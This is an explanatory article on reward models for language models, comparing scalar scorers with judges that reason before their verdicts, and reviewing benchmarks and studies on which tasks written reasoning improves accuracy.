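# When reasoning before judging makes reward models more accurate, by type of task

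## Scalar scorers, reasoning judges and how their accuracy is measured

A reward model judges how good a language model's answer is. Developers need one because they can't write a formula for much of what they want from a language model, such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Instead, they collect pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better, and train a model to predict which one was marked. The usual method, described by Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, is to copy the language model and train the copy on these pairs.

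Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe two other uses in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*: picking the best of several candidate answers while a system is running, and filtering model-written text before it enters a training set. In all three uses, a wrong verdict leads to worse results. In RLHF, for example, if the reward model gives the higher score to a fluent proof with a false step, training makes such proofs more common.

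Some reward models output only a number. Others write out an assessment before giving a verdict, and their builders hope that written reasoning will improve judging as it has improved problem solving. Researchers disagree about how much it does so and on which tasks, partly because they measured different things.

### A number for each answer

A scalar scorer, also called a "discriminative reward model", is a language model whose last layer has been replaced. The original layer assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The new one is a linear layer that outputs a single number, the score r(x, y) of answer y to prompt x. The Skywork-Reward family of open models is one example.

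The training data contain comparisons and no scores, so the builders need a rule that links the two. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If two answers to the same prompt have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that the first is the better one is

P(first is better) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

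Take scores of 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model puts a 73% probability on the first answer being better. Training then lowers the loss

loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse),

averaged over the labelled pairs. If the label agrees with the scores in the example, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the label goes the other way, it is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and the correction to the parameters is correspondingly larger.

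The formula uses only the gap between two scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%, so a score of 1.5 has no meaning on its own. Accuracy tests ignore the size of the gap and record only which answer scored higher. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat. One reward model gave the correct explanation 4.48 and a version with one wrong word ("entanglement" for "superposition") 4.47. A longer version with the same mistake got 4.66. An accuracy test would mark the model correct on the first comparison, despite the gap of only 0.01, and wrong when the correct explanation is compared with the longer version.

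A scalar scorer does any checking in a single pass through the network for each answer, and it cannot write down intermediate results.

### A verdict in words

A generative reward model keeps the next-token layer and gives its judgment as text. The prompt typically contains the question, two answers and an instruction to name the better one. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) built two versions that differ in what the model generates after this prompt.

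A verdict-only judge is a language model used as a classifier. It outputs the letter of the winning answer without reasoning first. Experimenters can measure the probability it assigns to each letter, and training raises the probability of the correct one.

A reasoning judge writes a chain of thought before it outputs the letter of the answer it prefers, so its choice depends on that text as well as on the question and the answers. One example is RM-R1, trained partly by reinforcement learning. Written reasoning can lead a judge to the deciding point or obscure it, as a comparison from Mahan and colleagues shows. The prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A names two, and answer B names three in a fuller sentence. Their trained reasoning judge wrote that B had more detail but that the user had asked for two species, and chose A. The same base model without that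 training also reasoned at length, discussing helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, but chose B.

Preference data contain labels but no reasoning, so training a reasoning judge takes an extra step. Mahan and colleagues had the model write its own chains of thought and sorted them by whether the verdict matched the label. In one variant they trained only on the correct chains, and in another they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the correct chains more likely relative to the incorrect ones. Other developers use reinforcement learning, rewarding the judge whenever its verdict matches the label.

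A text verdict can still be used as a training reward. Let p be the probability that an answer is better than a reference answer, estimated from the judge's token probabilities or from its votes over repeated samples. Then log(p / (1 − p)) serves as the score difference. For p = 0.73, this is about 1, the same difference as in the earlier example.

The verdict-only judge has few champions as a product, but it matters a great deal for the argument. A reasoning judge differs from a scalar scorer in two respects at once: it writes reasoning, and it usually compares both answers side by side where the scalar scorer handles each alone. When a reasoning judge wins such a contest, either difference could be the cause. The verdict-only judge shares the side-by-side format and lacks the reasoning, so it can separate them. (The boundary is not perfectly clean. Liu and colleagues describe a hybrid called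 CLoud, which writes a critique and then passes it to a linear layer for a numerical score. Since text comes before its verdict, it belongs with the reasoning judges for present purposes.)

### Six benchmarks and their labels

Researchers measure accuracy on fixed sets of prompts with answers already labelled as better or worse. For pairs of answers, they usually report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the answer labelled better. What this figure means depends on where the labels come from. Labels in correctness tasks follow from a checkable fact, such as a right result or working code, while labels in preference tasks record what people liked and can't be independently checked.

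RewardBench (Lambert and colleagues) was the first broad benchmark for reward models, and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is its harder successor. RM-Bench tests whether reward models detect small errors when the style of the answers changes. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) consists of pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, to difficult exam, puzzle, mathematics and programming questions. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 49 real-world scenarios. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has one part for human preference and one for correctness. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) traces PPE's human labels to Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two models. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) gives the sizes of PPE's two parts.

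| Benchmark | Contents | Where the labels come from | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs in chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning (mathematics and code), plus older preference test sets | Chat: stronger against weaker models, and ratings. Hard chat: similar ratings and trick answers. Safety: whether the model ought to refuse. Reasoning: right against wrong solutions | 50% |
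| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts in six domains, mostly one right answer among four | Differs by domain: two model judges in agreement, checking programs, majority votes, rubrics, manual checks | 25%; the Ties domain has its own score |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety, each answer in three styles | Planted factual errors, unit tests, known answers, appropriate refusal or compliance | 50% |
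| JudgeBench | 350 pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding | Answer keys and tests | 50% for a scalar scorer; 25% for a generative judge that tosses a coin each time |
| RMB | Helpfulness and harmlessness, as pairs and as larger sets | Agreement with people or model judges | 50% on pairs, lower on larger sets |
| PPE | 16,038 preference pairs; 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each | Human votes for the first part, checkable answers for the second | 50% on pairs |

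Categories with the same name can test different things, so a finding about "chat" on RM-Bench may not hold on RewardBench. In RM-Bench, "chat" tests factual correctness. Liu, Yao and colleagues removed prompts unrelated to factual knowledge, inserted factual errors into good answers, and had annotators confirm the errors. In RewardBench, some "chat" pairs contrast an answer by GPT-4 Turbo with one by Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model, so a judge can often pick the right answer by recognising the stronger model's style.

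A judge cannot always reach 100% accuracy. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on some older human-preference test sets at between 60% and 70%, because the annotators disagreed among themselves. A judge that scores 65% on such a set may have learned nearly all it can, whereas 65% on a set of verified proofs would mean real mistakes on about a third of them. Correctness labels can also be wrong. For the factuality part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues asked two language models whether each answer was accurate, kept the answers on which both agreed, and checked some by hand. Mistakes that both models make can remain in the labels.

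In RewardBench 2, the right answer has to beat three wrong ones, so a scalar scorer's result can never exceed its pairwise accuracy on the same answers. Several later papers split the items into pairs, which raises the guessing level from 25% to 50%, so figures from the two formats are not directly comparable. Questions in the Ties domain, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, have many right answers. The Ties score combines whether every right answer ranks above every wrong one with whether the gap between the two groups exceeds the spread among the right answers.

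JudgeBench's scoring rule can penalise guessing by generative judges more than guessing by scalar scorers. Generative judges tend to favour an answer for its position in the prompt, so Tan and colleagues show them every pair twice, with the order swapped, and count contradictory verdicts as wrong. Scalar scorers score each answer separately, so this rule does not penalise them. Suppose a scalar scorer and a generative judge can both identify the right answer in 40 pairs out of 100 and guess on the other 60. The scalar scorer gets about 30 of the 60 right and ends at 70%. The generative judge, if it guesses independently each time, is right in both orders on only about 15 and ends at 55%. Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's 50.86% with a plain prompt as no better than random guessing, which is true against a baseline of 50%, but independent guesses in each order would score about 25%. The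 rule is reasonable for a judge in practical use, but it makes a scalar scorer's lead of a few points on JudgeBench weak evidence about which of the two can identify the right answer in more pairs.

### Verdicts corrected and verdicts spoiled

To measure what reasoning contributes, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, subtract a judge's accuracy without reasoning from its accuracy with it. The pairs that the judge gets right both ways appear in both figures and cancel out, and the pairs it gets wrong both ways appear in neither. What remains is

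gain = share of verdicts corrected − share of verdicts spoiled.

In a hypothetical test of 100 response pairs, a judge is right on 70 with or without reasoning and wrong on 14 either way. Reasoning corrects 12 wrong verdicts and makes 4 correct ones wrong, so accuracy rises 8 points, from 74% to 82%.

Many verdicts can change even when the average effect is small. A gain of 8 could come from 8 corrections and no new errors, or from 20 corrections and 12 new errors. In the original example, someone who knew in advance which mode to trust on each pair would reach 86% accuracy, more than either mode alone.

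By the same formula, reasoning can add little to a judge that is already accurate. A judge that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points and lose as many as 95. Zhang and colleagues found that choosing the better mode left less room for improvement in larger models, because these made fewer mistakes without reasoning. In their case studies, reasoning corrected verdicts where the judge had to verify something, such as an intermediate step in a calculation, and made correct verdicts wrong where the reasoning wandered into irrelevant considerations.

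Small test sets make both terms noisy. The 8-point gain comes from 16 pairs where the verdict changed, 12 for the better and 4 for the worse. If reasoning made no difference on average, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. The coding part of JudgeBench has 42 pairs, so one pair changes accuracy by 2.4 points. GPT-4o's coding accuracy fell from 61.90% to 59.52%, a net change of one pair, when Tan and colleagues replaced its plain prompt with one that asked for reasoning.

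### Three ways to run the comparison

Leaderboards are easy to find but hard to interpret, because the models they compare differ in base model, training data and training method as well as in whether they reason. In one table in *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the training sets range from 9,000 to 2.5 million examples. On RewardBench 2's own leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, scored 89.8% in mathematics, while the best scalar scorer listed there scored 77.6%. Differences other than reasoning may explain some of that gap.

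Malik and colleagues trained a series of scalar scorers, which generate no text, and varied the base model and the training data. In mathematics the base model mattered most, and scorers built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct beat scorers ten times their size built on Llama models. The data mattered in other areas, with one preference dataset helping on safety and another on factuality. Since these differences arise without any reasoning, a leaderboard can't separate them from the effect of reasoning. It can still show which available model does best on a benchmark today, which is all some users need to know.

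A matched training comparison starts every model from the same base model and trains it on the same data. Mahan and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and UltraFeedback, a set of 61,000 general instruction-following pairs. On held-out pairs from the same set, the scalar scorer and the verdict-only judge both scored about 73% to 74%, and the reasoning judge trained with DPO scored 73.9%. Once every model had been trained for the task, reasoning did not measurably improve accuracy on pairs similar to the training data.

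Reward models with the same base model and training data can still differ in training objective, which can matter as much as the reasoning. The reasoning judge that Mahan and colleagues trained only on its own successful chains scored 67.4% on the same test, 6.5 points below the DPO version. If they had tested only the simpler method, reasoning would have appeared to reduce accuracy. The models compared also used different amounts of computation, because each reasoning judge's score is a majority vote over 32 samples. Voting added 1.6 points on UltraFeedback.

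A same-weights comparison, which tests one model with reasoning switched on and off, gives the tightest control over reasoning. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which have a thinking mode that makes them write a long chain of thought before answering. The base model, data and training objective are the same in both conditions, so any gap in accuracy is due to the mode. This is the right experiment for someone who already runs such a model and must decide whether thinking is worth the extra compute.

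Comparing a model with its reasoning switched on and off cannot replace a comparison with a scalar scorer, because the switched-off model is a poor substitute for one. A scalar scorer is trained solely to complete its evaluation in a single pass, whereas a reasoning model learns to do part of the evaluation in writing, and its verdict depends on what it wrote. With reasoning switched off, the model has to give an immediate verdict, which its training may never have required. Qwen3 has a further handicap because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, developers of such models train them to solve problems and do not explicitly train them to judge.

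Figures from Mahan and colleagues suggest how large the distortion can be. Before any training as a judge, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 52.25% on UltraFeedback with an immediate verdict, little better than guessing, and 67.75% when it reasoned and voted, a gain of 15.5 points with the same weights. After training on preference pairs, the same base model scored around 73% to 74% with immediate verdicts, higher than the untrained model scored with reasoning and voting. It is less certain how far this holds for a model trained specifically as a reasoning judge, because some of what it learned about judging may remain when the reasoning is off. But even when switching reasoning on produces a large gain, a trained scalar scorer could do just as well.

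## The case for reasoning before every verdict

Some researchers hold that judging is a reasoning task, whatever the answers are about. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) state this view most fully in *RM-R1*. They argue that a judge choosing between two answers has to infer which criteria matter to the people whose preferences it predicts, trade those criteria off where they conflict, and consider what each answer might lead to. In their opening example, the worse answer would do emotional harm, and a judge without long reasoning misses the harm.

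A second argument is that a scalar scorer does about the same amount of computation on every input, however hard it is. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) presents long written reasoning as a remedy, because the judge can write more when a pair is difficult. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonGRM*, add that the reasoning must reach the right verdict without digressing. They attribute the weakness of earlier reasoning judges to noisy chains of thought.

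If this view is right, written reasoning should raise accuracy in every category, chat included.

### How RM-R1 reaches a verdict

RM-R1 is a family of reasoning judges with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Its prompt instructs the model to first classify the question as "reasoning" or "chat". "Reasoning" covers mathematics, code and anything that needs specialist knowledge or several steps of inference. "Chat" covers open-ended and factual conversation, stylistic rewriting and safety questions.

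For a reasoning question, the model solves the problem itself and then checks both answers against its solution. For a chat question, it writes a rubric for that question, weights each criterion and justifies the weights. In both cases it then compares the answers, quoting or summarising them, and names the better one.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the chat procedure with a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Answer A is a bare list of eleven symptoms, and answer B explains seven. RM-R1 gave accuracy the largest weight, 40%, flagged two items in A ("painful red or yellow skin lesions" and "vision loss"), and chose B, the answer labelled better. A version without the first training stage wrote a rubric that covered relevance, comprehensiveness and clarity but not accuracy, and chose A.

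In this example, RM-R1 reaches the verdict that matches the label, but one of the two errors it found is doubtful, because sickle-cell disease can damage the eyes.

### Two stages of training

The first stage is distillation, in which a model learns to imitate text written by stronger models. Chen and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write judgments for a sample of the training pairs. About a quarter ended in the wrong verdict, mostly on the harder chat pairs. For each of these, they gave OpenAI's o3 the failed judgment and the correct verdict and had it write a new judgment. So on many of the harder chat pairs, RM-R1 learned from reasoning written by a model that had been given the correct verdict. The finished set contained about 8,700 judgments, roughly 12% of the training data.

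The second stage is reinforcement learning on about 64,000 pairs. The model writes seven judgments of each pair and receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. An algorithm named group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then compares each judgment with its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose five of the seven verdicts are right. The mean reward is about 0.43 and the standard deviation about 0.90, so each right judgment has an advantage of 0.63 and each wrong one −1.58. Training makes the text of the right judgments, including the reasoning, more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. If all seven verdicts are the same, the advantages are zero and the pair doesn't help training favour some judgments over others.

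Chen and colleagues also dropped about 30% of the Skywork preference set from their training data. In that part, the rejected answers all contained a formatting marker that the accepted answers lacked, so a judge could have learned to look for the marker. About two thirds of the 72,000 pairs they list are mathematics, code or other reasoning problems.

Because the reward depends only on the verdict, a judge gets the full reward for a correct verdict even when its reasoning is bad. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) proposes multiplying the reward for the verdict by a reward for the rationale, so that a judgment has to do well on both. With the rest of the training unchanged, this produced a more accurate judge than rewarding the verdict alone, with substantial gains in code. When only the rationale was rewarded, the model gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

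### RM-R1's results by category

RM-R1's lead over scalar scorers depends heavily on the category. On RM-Bench, the 32B version built on a DeepSeek reasoning model scored 91.8% in mathematics and 74.1% in code, compared with 71.4% and 59.4% for the best scalar scorer in each category. In chat, which on this benchmark means factual correctness, it led by 74.2% to 71.3%, and in safety it trailed the best scalar scorer by 0.3 points.

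The ranking is different on RewardBench. The scalar scorer INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B beat every version of RM-R1 in all four categories and scored 95.1% overall, compared with 91.4% for the best RM-R1. Leaderboard rankings like these don't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Chen and colleagues also tested their design choices one at a time, starting from Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct. The figures are percentage accuracies on RewardBench.

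| Version of the model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 |
| The same, with rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 |
| The same, with rubrics and sorting | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 |
| RM-R1 (distillation added) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but it produced most of the improvement, accounting for 7.2 of the 8.8 points gained in Chat Hard and 8.1 of the 8.9 in Reasoning. Sorting the questions added 2.1 points in Reasoning. Distillation removed about half of that gain but restored the accuracy lost in Chat. No version improved on the original model in Chat.

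All the trained versions write reasoning, so the table can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of training on preference pairs. Another experiment comes closer by training the same base model on the same data to give its verdict immediately. This model scored 90.9% on RewardBench, half a point below RM-R1. The untrained model had scored 85.8%, so training without reasoning achieved 5.1 of the 5.6 points that RM-R1 gained.

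Reasoning made more difference on the other two benchmarks. RM-R1 scored 79.1% on RM-Bench, compared with 75.4% for the verdict-only judge, and 73.0% on RMB, compared with 65.9%. The RMB result is the paper's best evidence for the general claim, because that benchmark covers helpfulness and harmlessness in everyday scenarios and is not mainly a test of mathematics or code.

Part of the gap may come from the training objective, because RM-R1 used reinforcement learning while the verdict-only judge learned by imitation. In a smaller experiment without this difference, Chen and colleagues trained two models by imitation on the distillation examples, one with the written reasoning and one with only the verdicts. The model trained with reasoning scored 5.1 points higher on RMB and 0.2 points higher on RewardBench. However, Claude and o3 wrote that reasoning, so the model may have gained from their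 knowledge as well as from learning to reason.

Two further trends fit the view that judges should reason before every verdict. The relative improvement from training increased with model size across the three sizes, and a 14B judge became more accurate as Chen and colleagues raised its token limit from 512 to 8,192. Both results are averaged over the three benchmarks, so they don't show whether judges improved as much on chat as on mathematics.

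### J1 and the meaning of Chat Hard

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning, without a distillation stage, to train reasoning judges from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The 22,000 training pairs needed no human labels. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the rejected answer was one with a wrong result. For 17,000 prompts from real chat logs, a language model altered the user's instruction and answered the altered version, and that answer became the rejected one. Before giving a verdict, the resulting judges list criteria, write their own reference answer and recheck the answers being judged, typically in about 500 tokens.

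On RewardBench, training raised the 70B judge's accuracy from 77.4% to 90.1% in Chat Hard, from 77.6% to 91.9% in Safety and from 89.6% to 94.9% in Reasoning. Its accuracy in Chat fell from 96.9% to 96.1%. The 8B judge rose from 46.1% to 80.3% in Chat Hard and stayed at about 93% in Chat. Chen, Gao and colleagues report a similar pattern for Qwen 2.5 7B, which gained 16 points in Chat Hard and lost 3 in Chat after training on selected chains of thought.

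The "Chat Hard" category contains few disputes over taste, so gains of this size there don't prove that reasoning helps with conversation in general. Lambert and colleagues filled much of the category with trick pairs, in which one answer does what the instruction asks and the other reads well but does something slightly different. To get such a pair right, a judge has to compare each answer with the wording of the request, which is a kind of checking.

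J1's training data contains nearly the same trick, because the rejected answer in each of its 17,000 chat pairs responds to an altered instruction. Whitehouse and colleagues did not train a verdict-only judge on these pairs, so their results can't show how much of the Chat Hard gain came from practice with the trick and how much from the reasoning.

PPE separates correctness from human preference more cleanly. The 70B judge rose from 65.7% to 72.9% on pairs with checkable answers, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on pairs labelled by human votes. Noise in the votes may explain some of this difference, since the far larger DeepSeek-R1 reached only 68.0% on those pairs. The 8B judge started lower and improved by similar amounts on both parts, gaining 4.5 points on correctness and 3.9 on human votes. The weaker judge evidently still had room to improve at predicting human preferences, though here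 too training and reasoning changed together.

### The same model with thinking on and off

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had three small Qwen3 models judge RewardBench with thinking mode on and off, keeping each model's weights and the prompt the same. The models saw every pair in both orders, so favouring the first answer could not raise the score. Accuracies are in per cent.

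| Model | Thinking | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | off | 64.0 | 44.5 | 51.5 |
| 0.6B | on | 83.0 | 46.6 | 70.3 |
| 1.7B | off | 86.5 | 46.6 | 65.8 |
| 1.7B | on | 93.0 | 60.1 | 86.9 |
| 4B | off | 95.1 | 60.1 | 77.1 |
| 4B | on | 96.1 | 78.8 | 96.1 |

Accuracy rose in all nine comparisons, which is what the view predicts. (In Safety, which the table leaves out, written rubrics helped the two larger models more than thinking did.)

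In Jayarao and colleagues' main results, thinking improved accuracy more in Reasoning than in Chat Hard at every model size: 18.8 points against 2.1 for the smallest model, 21.1 against 13.5 for the middle one, and 19.0 against 18.7 for the largest. Yet they write that Chat Hard consistently shows the largest gap between the two modes. A separate count of the 4B model's verdicts does show a larger gain in Chat Hard, where thinking corrected 22.5% of verdicts and made 4.0% wrong, compared with 16.6% and 1.7% in Reasoning. But that count implies an accuracy of 81.6% in Reasoning without thinking, while the main results give 77.1%.

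The 4B model gained only one point in Chat, but it was already right 95.1% of the time, so the share of errors that thinking removed is a fairer measure. For the 4B model, this was 83% in Reasoning, 47% in Chat Hard and 20% in Chat. The smaller models made more errors in Chat without thinking, and thinking removed about half of them, which does support reasoning before every verdict. However, many of the easy Chat pairs compare a strong model's answer with one from a far weaker model. The gain therefore shows that thinking helped small models see obvious differences in quality, but not that it helps with close questions of taste.

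The 4B model also judged a sample of RewardBench in 23 languages. Its accuracy stayed at about 94% on Chat but rose by 10.9 points on Chat Hard and 20.3 points on Reasoning.

Jayarao and colleagues found that thinking took relatively little compute, measured in arithmetic operations. For the 4B model, it used 1.8 times as much compute as an immediate verdict and added 10.5 points of accuracy on average. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt used 8.2 times as much and added 4.5 points. When they gave the non-thinking model a reference answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, accuracy rose by 10.3 points in Chat Hard and 8.6 in Reasoning, roughly half of what thinking added. Part of the benefit of thinking may therefore come from having a good answer to compare against, which RM-R1's instruction to solve the problem first also provides.

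### Resistance to irrelevant cues

People who favor reasoning before every verdict expect it to make a judge less sensitive to irrelevant changes. Jayarao and colleagues tested this on the 4B model by measuring how consistent its verdicts on 1,000 RewardBench pairs stayed when they changed something irrelevant.

When the two answers were swapped, 83.4% of verdicts stayed consistent without thinking and 91.3% with it. Thinking also raised consistency from 86.6% to 91.8% when the judge was falsely told that 90% of people preferred one answer, and from 87.8% to 93.2% when it was given invented demographic details about an answer's author. The improvement was smaller for irrelevant remarks, at 4.6 points, and for naming the author as, say, "ChatGPT" or "Human Expert", at 2.0 points.

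The largest improvement came in the verbosity test, where another model padded the worse answer: consistency rose from 73.9% to 83.5%. Those figures average only two categories, Chat Hard (59.5% to 71.9%) and Reasoning (88.3% to 95.1%), because the test used pairs with verifiable labels. The test therefore doesn't show whether thinking reduces a judge's bias toward longer answers when the choice is a matter of taste.

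Thinking did not always improve consistency. When the prompt named the author of an answer, thinking lowered consistency from 97.7% to 96.9% in Chat and from 85.7% to 83.7% in Chat Hard. When the order of the answers was swapped, consistency in Chat was 95.25% with or without thinking. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a judge can give the same wrong verdict under every variation.

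### Against a trained verdict-only judge

Jayarao and colleagues tested small models, none of them trained as judges. Without thinking, a 4B model scored 60.1% on Chat Hard, so it had much room to improve. *Reward Reasoning Model* compares trained judges at larger scale. Its reasoning judges started as DeepSeek reasoning models of 7 and 32 billion parameters and were trained by reinforcement learning on about 420,000 preference pairs. Another judge, DirectJudge, had the same base models and training data but was trained to give its verdict immediately.

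At 32B, the reasoning judge was clearly more accurate in Reasoning (98.3% against 90.9%) but less accurate in Chat Hard (81.1% against 85.1%) and Chat (94.7% against 96.1%). A majority vote over 16 judgments closed the gap in Chat but raised Chat Hard only to 81.4%. The original Chat gap is about five pairs and could be chance. The Chat Hard gap is about 18 pairs and contrasts with the large gains that thinking gave the untrained 4B model. A judge can apparently learn to catch trick answers in a single pass if it trains on enough preference pairs.

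At 7B, the reasoning judge beat DirectJudge by less than 2 points in each of the two chat categories and by 10.5 points in the Reasoning category. It also did better on PandaLM Test, whose human preference labels cover clarity and formality as well as correctness. It agreed with those labels 78.8% of the time at 32B, against 76.7% for DirectJudge, and 72.9% of the time at 7B, against 70.3%. The 7B gain on these human preferences was about a quarter of the gain in the Reasoning category.

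## The case for reasoning only when a verdict needs checking

Other researchers expect written reasoning to help only where a verdict depends on steps that a judge can check, such as a calculation or the output of a program. On other tasks, they think reasoning either leaves the verdict unchanged or turns a correct verdict into a wrong one. Their view is consistent with a result in *Reward Reasoning Model*, where the 32B reasoning judge beat DirectJudge in the Reasoning category but lost to it in Chat Hard.

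### From solving problems to judging answers

This view comes from research on problem solving. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons, from 110 papers, of language models answering questions with and without a chain of thought ("CoT"). The chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points in symbolic tasks such as tracing an algorithm, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. In all other categories together, the average score was 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without.

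Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, as much as 95% of the gain from reasoning came from items where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign.

To find out why, Sprague and colleagues split mathematics and logic problems into planning, where the model turns the question into a program or a set of formulas, and execution, where it works out the result. On many datasets, the model gained little from writing a plan and then answering immediately. It usually had to work through the plan in writing to get most of the benefit, and giving the plan to a Python interpreter or a theorem prover usually worked better still. Chain of thought seems to help mainly by letting the model write out its calculations, which would explain why it adds so little where there is nothing to calculate.

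A result about solving problems may not carry over to judging, because a judge starts with two finished answers. In mathematics the judge may only have to check a result, which can take far fewer steps than finding it, so reasoning could help less. Reasoning could help more on questions without any calculation, since the judge can still need to compare each answer with the instruction point by point. The meta-analysis's limited evidence on judging is mixed. A chain of thought helped a lot on one proprietary set of dialogue evaluations but didn't help in the studies of essay scoring.

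### The share of items that need reasoning

In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate, from 1 to 10, how much reasoning it takes to judge each item in PandaLM's test set. They counted a rating of 5 or more as needing reasoning. They then compared two judges with the same base model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and the same training set. One learned by imitation and states its scores before explaining them, so the explanation can't affect the verdict. The other, JudgeLRM, learned by reinforcement learning and reasons first. They measured both judges' performance by F1, which combines precision and recall.

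| Type of question | Items that need reasoning | Scores first | Reasoning first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office productivity | 6.7% | 74.9 | 74.9 | 0.0 |
| Social and professional networking | 11.5% | 58.4 | 60.2 | +1.7 |
| Search and information | 18.5% | 58.1 | 60.4 | +2.3 |
| Everyday life | 24.2% | 60.8 | 65.0 | +4.3 |
| Entertainment and media | 28.7% | 62.5 | 67.0 | +4.5 |

The advantage of judges that reason before giving a verdict grows steadily with the share of items that need reasoning. But this trend rests on only five data points, and the judges also differ in training objective, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. When Chen, Hu and colleagues added a small reward for reasoning chains of more than 120 tokens, F1 on the full test set fell from 75.1 to 71.3.

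The ratings are doubtful. In one item, the task is to find a solution of x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0, and the two answers are x = 2 and x = 0. The rating model gave the item a 3, with the explanation that substituting the values is simple arithmetic and that x = 2 is correct. But substituting 2 gives −20, and the only real solution is 4. All three human annotators had called the pair a tie. Judging this item takes only a few steps, but a judge that skips them can easily get it wrong.

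A request for study notes on the history of the United States got a 7. One answer was vague and repetitive, and the other listed fourteen dated events. The judge trained by imitation gave both answers 5 out of 10. JudgeLRM gave the vague answer 2 and the other 9, and identified the wrong founding year in the vague one. So a writing task can contain facts to check, and the subject of a question doesn't reliably show whether its verdict needs checking.

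### Three Qwen3 models with thinking on and off

The most direct test of this view comes from Zhang and colleagues, who ran each of their three Qwen3 models with and without thinking on pairs from JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Overall, thinking raised accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the 1.7B model, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4B model and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the 8B model. It also used about 19 times as many tokens as not thinking for the 1.7B model and about 6 times as many for the other two.

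On all three benchmarks, mathematics and coding gained the most accuracy for the extra tokens that thinking used. Safety and knowledge gained little, and in some cases thinking lowered accuracy. The average gain on a benchmark therefore depends on its mix of questions. In this experiment, half of the 620 JudgeBench pairs are knowledge questions, and about a quarter are mathematics or coding.

Two details of the set-up affect what the results mean. The prompt for the non-thinking mode still asked for a short explanation before the verdict, so the experiment compares a long chain of thought with a short one. A judge that gave its verdict immediately might have done worse, which would have made the gain from reasoning larger. The chat category for RewardBench also combines the easy pairs with the trick pairs of Chat Hard, two groups for which Jayarao and colleagues had found very different gains.

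### Needed, redundant and harmful reasoning

Zhang and colleagues also describe three patterns in individual verdicts, with an example of each. One JudgeBench mathematics problem requires counting the factors of 7 in the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 contributes a second factor, so the total is 8. Answer B missed the extra factor. The non-thinking judge identified an error in how B handled 49 but still preferred B because its explanation was more detailed. With thinking on, the judge calculated the total, found the undercount and correctly chose A.

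The paper's example of redundant reasoning is an RM-Bench question about why Mars looks red. In one answer the cause is iron oxide, and in the other it is copper oxide. The judge chose the iron oxide answer with or without thinking, so the long chain of thought only added computation.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate harmful reasoning with a medical question from JudgeBench about testing a patient's sense of vibration with a tuning fork. Without thinking, the judge correctly chose answer B, which had selected option D. With thinking on, it chose answer A, criticising B for mentioning the dominant arm and for not fully explaining why a 128 Hz fork is better than a 256 Hz one. They blame the error on irrelevant considerations.

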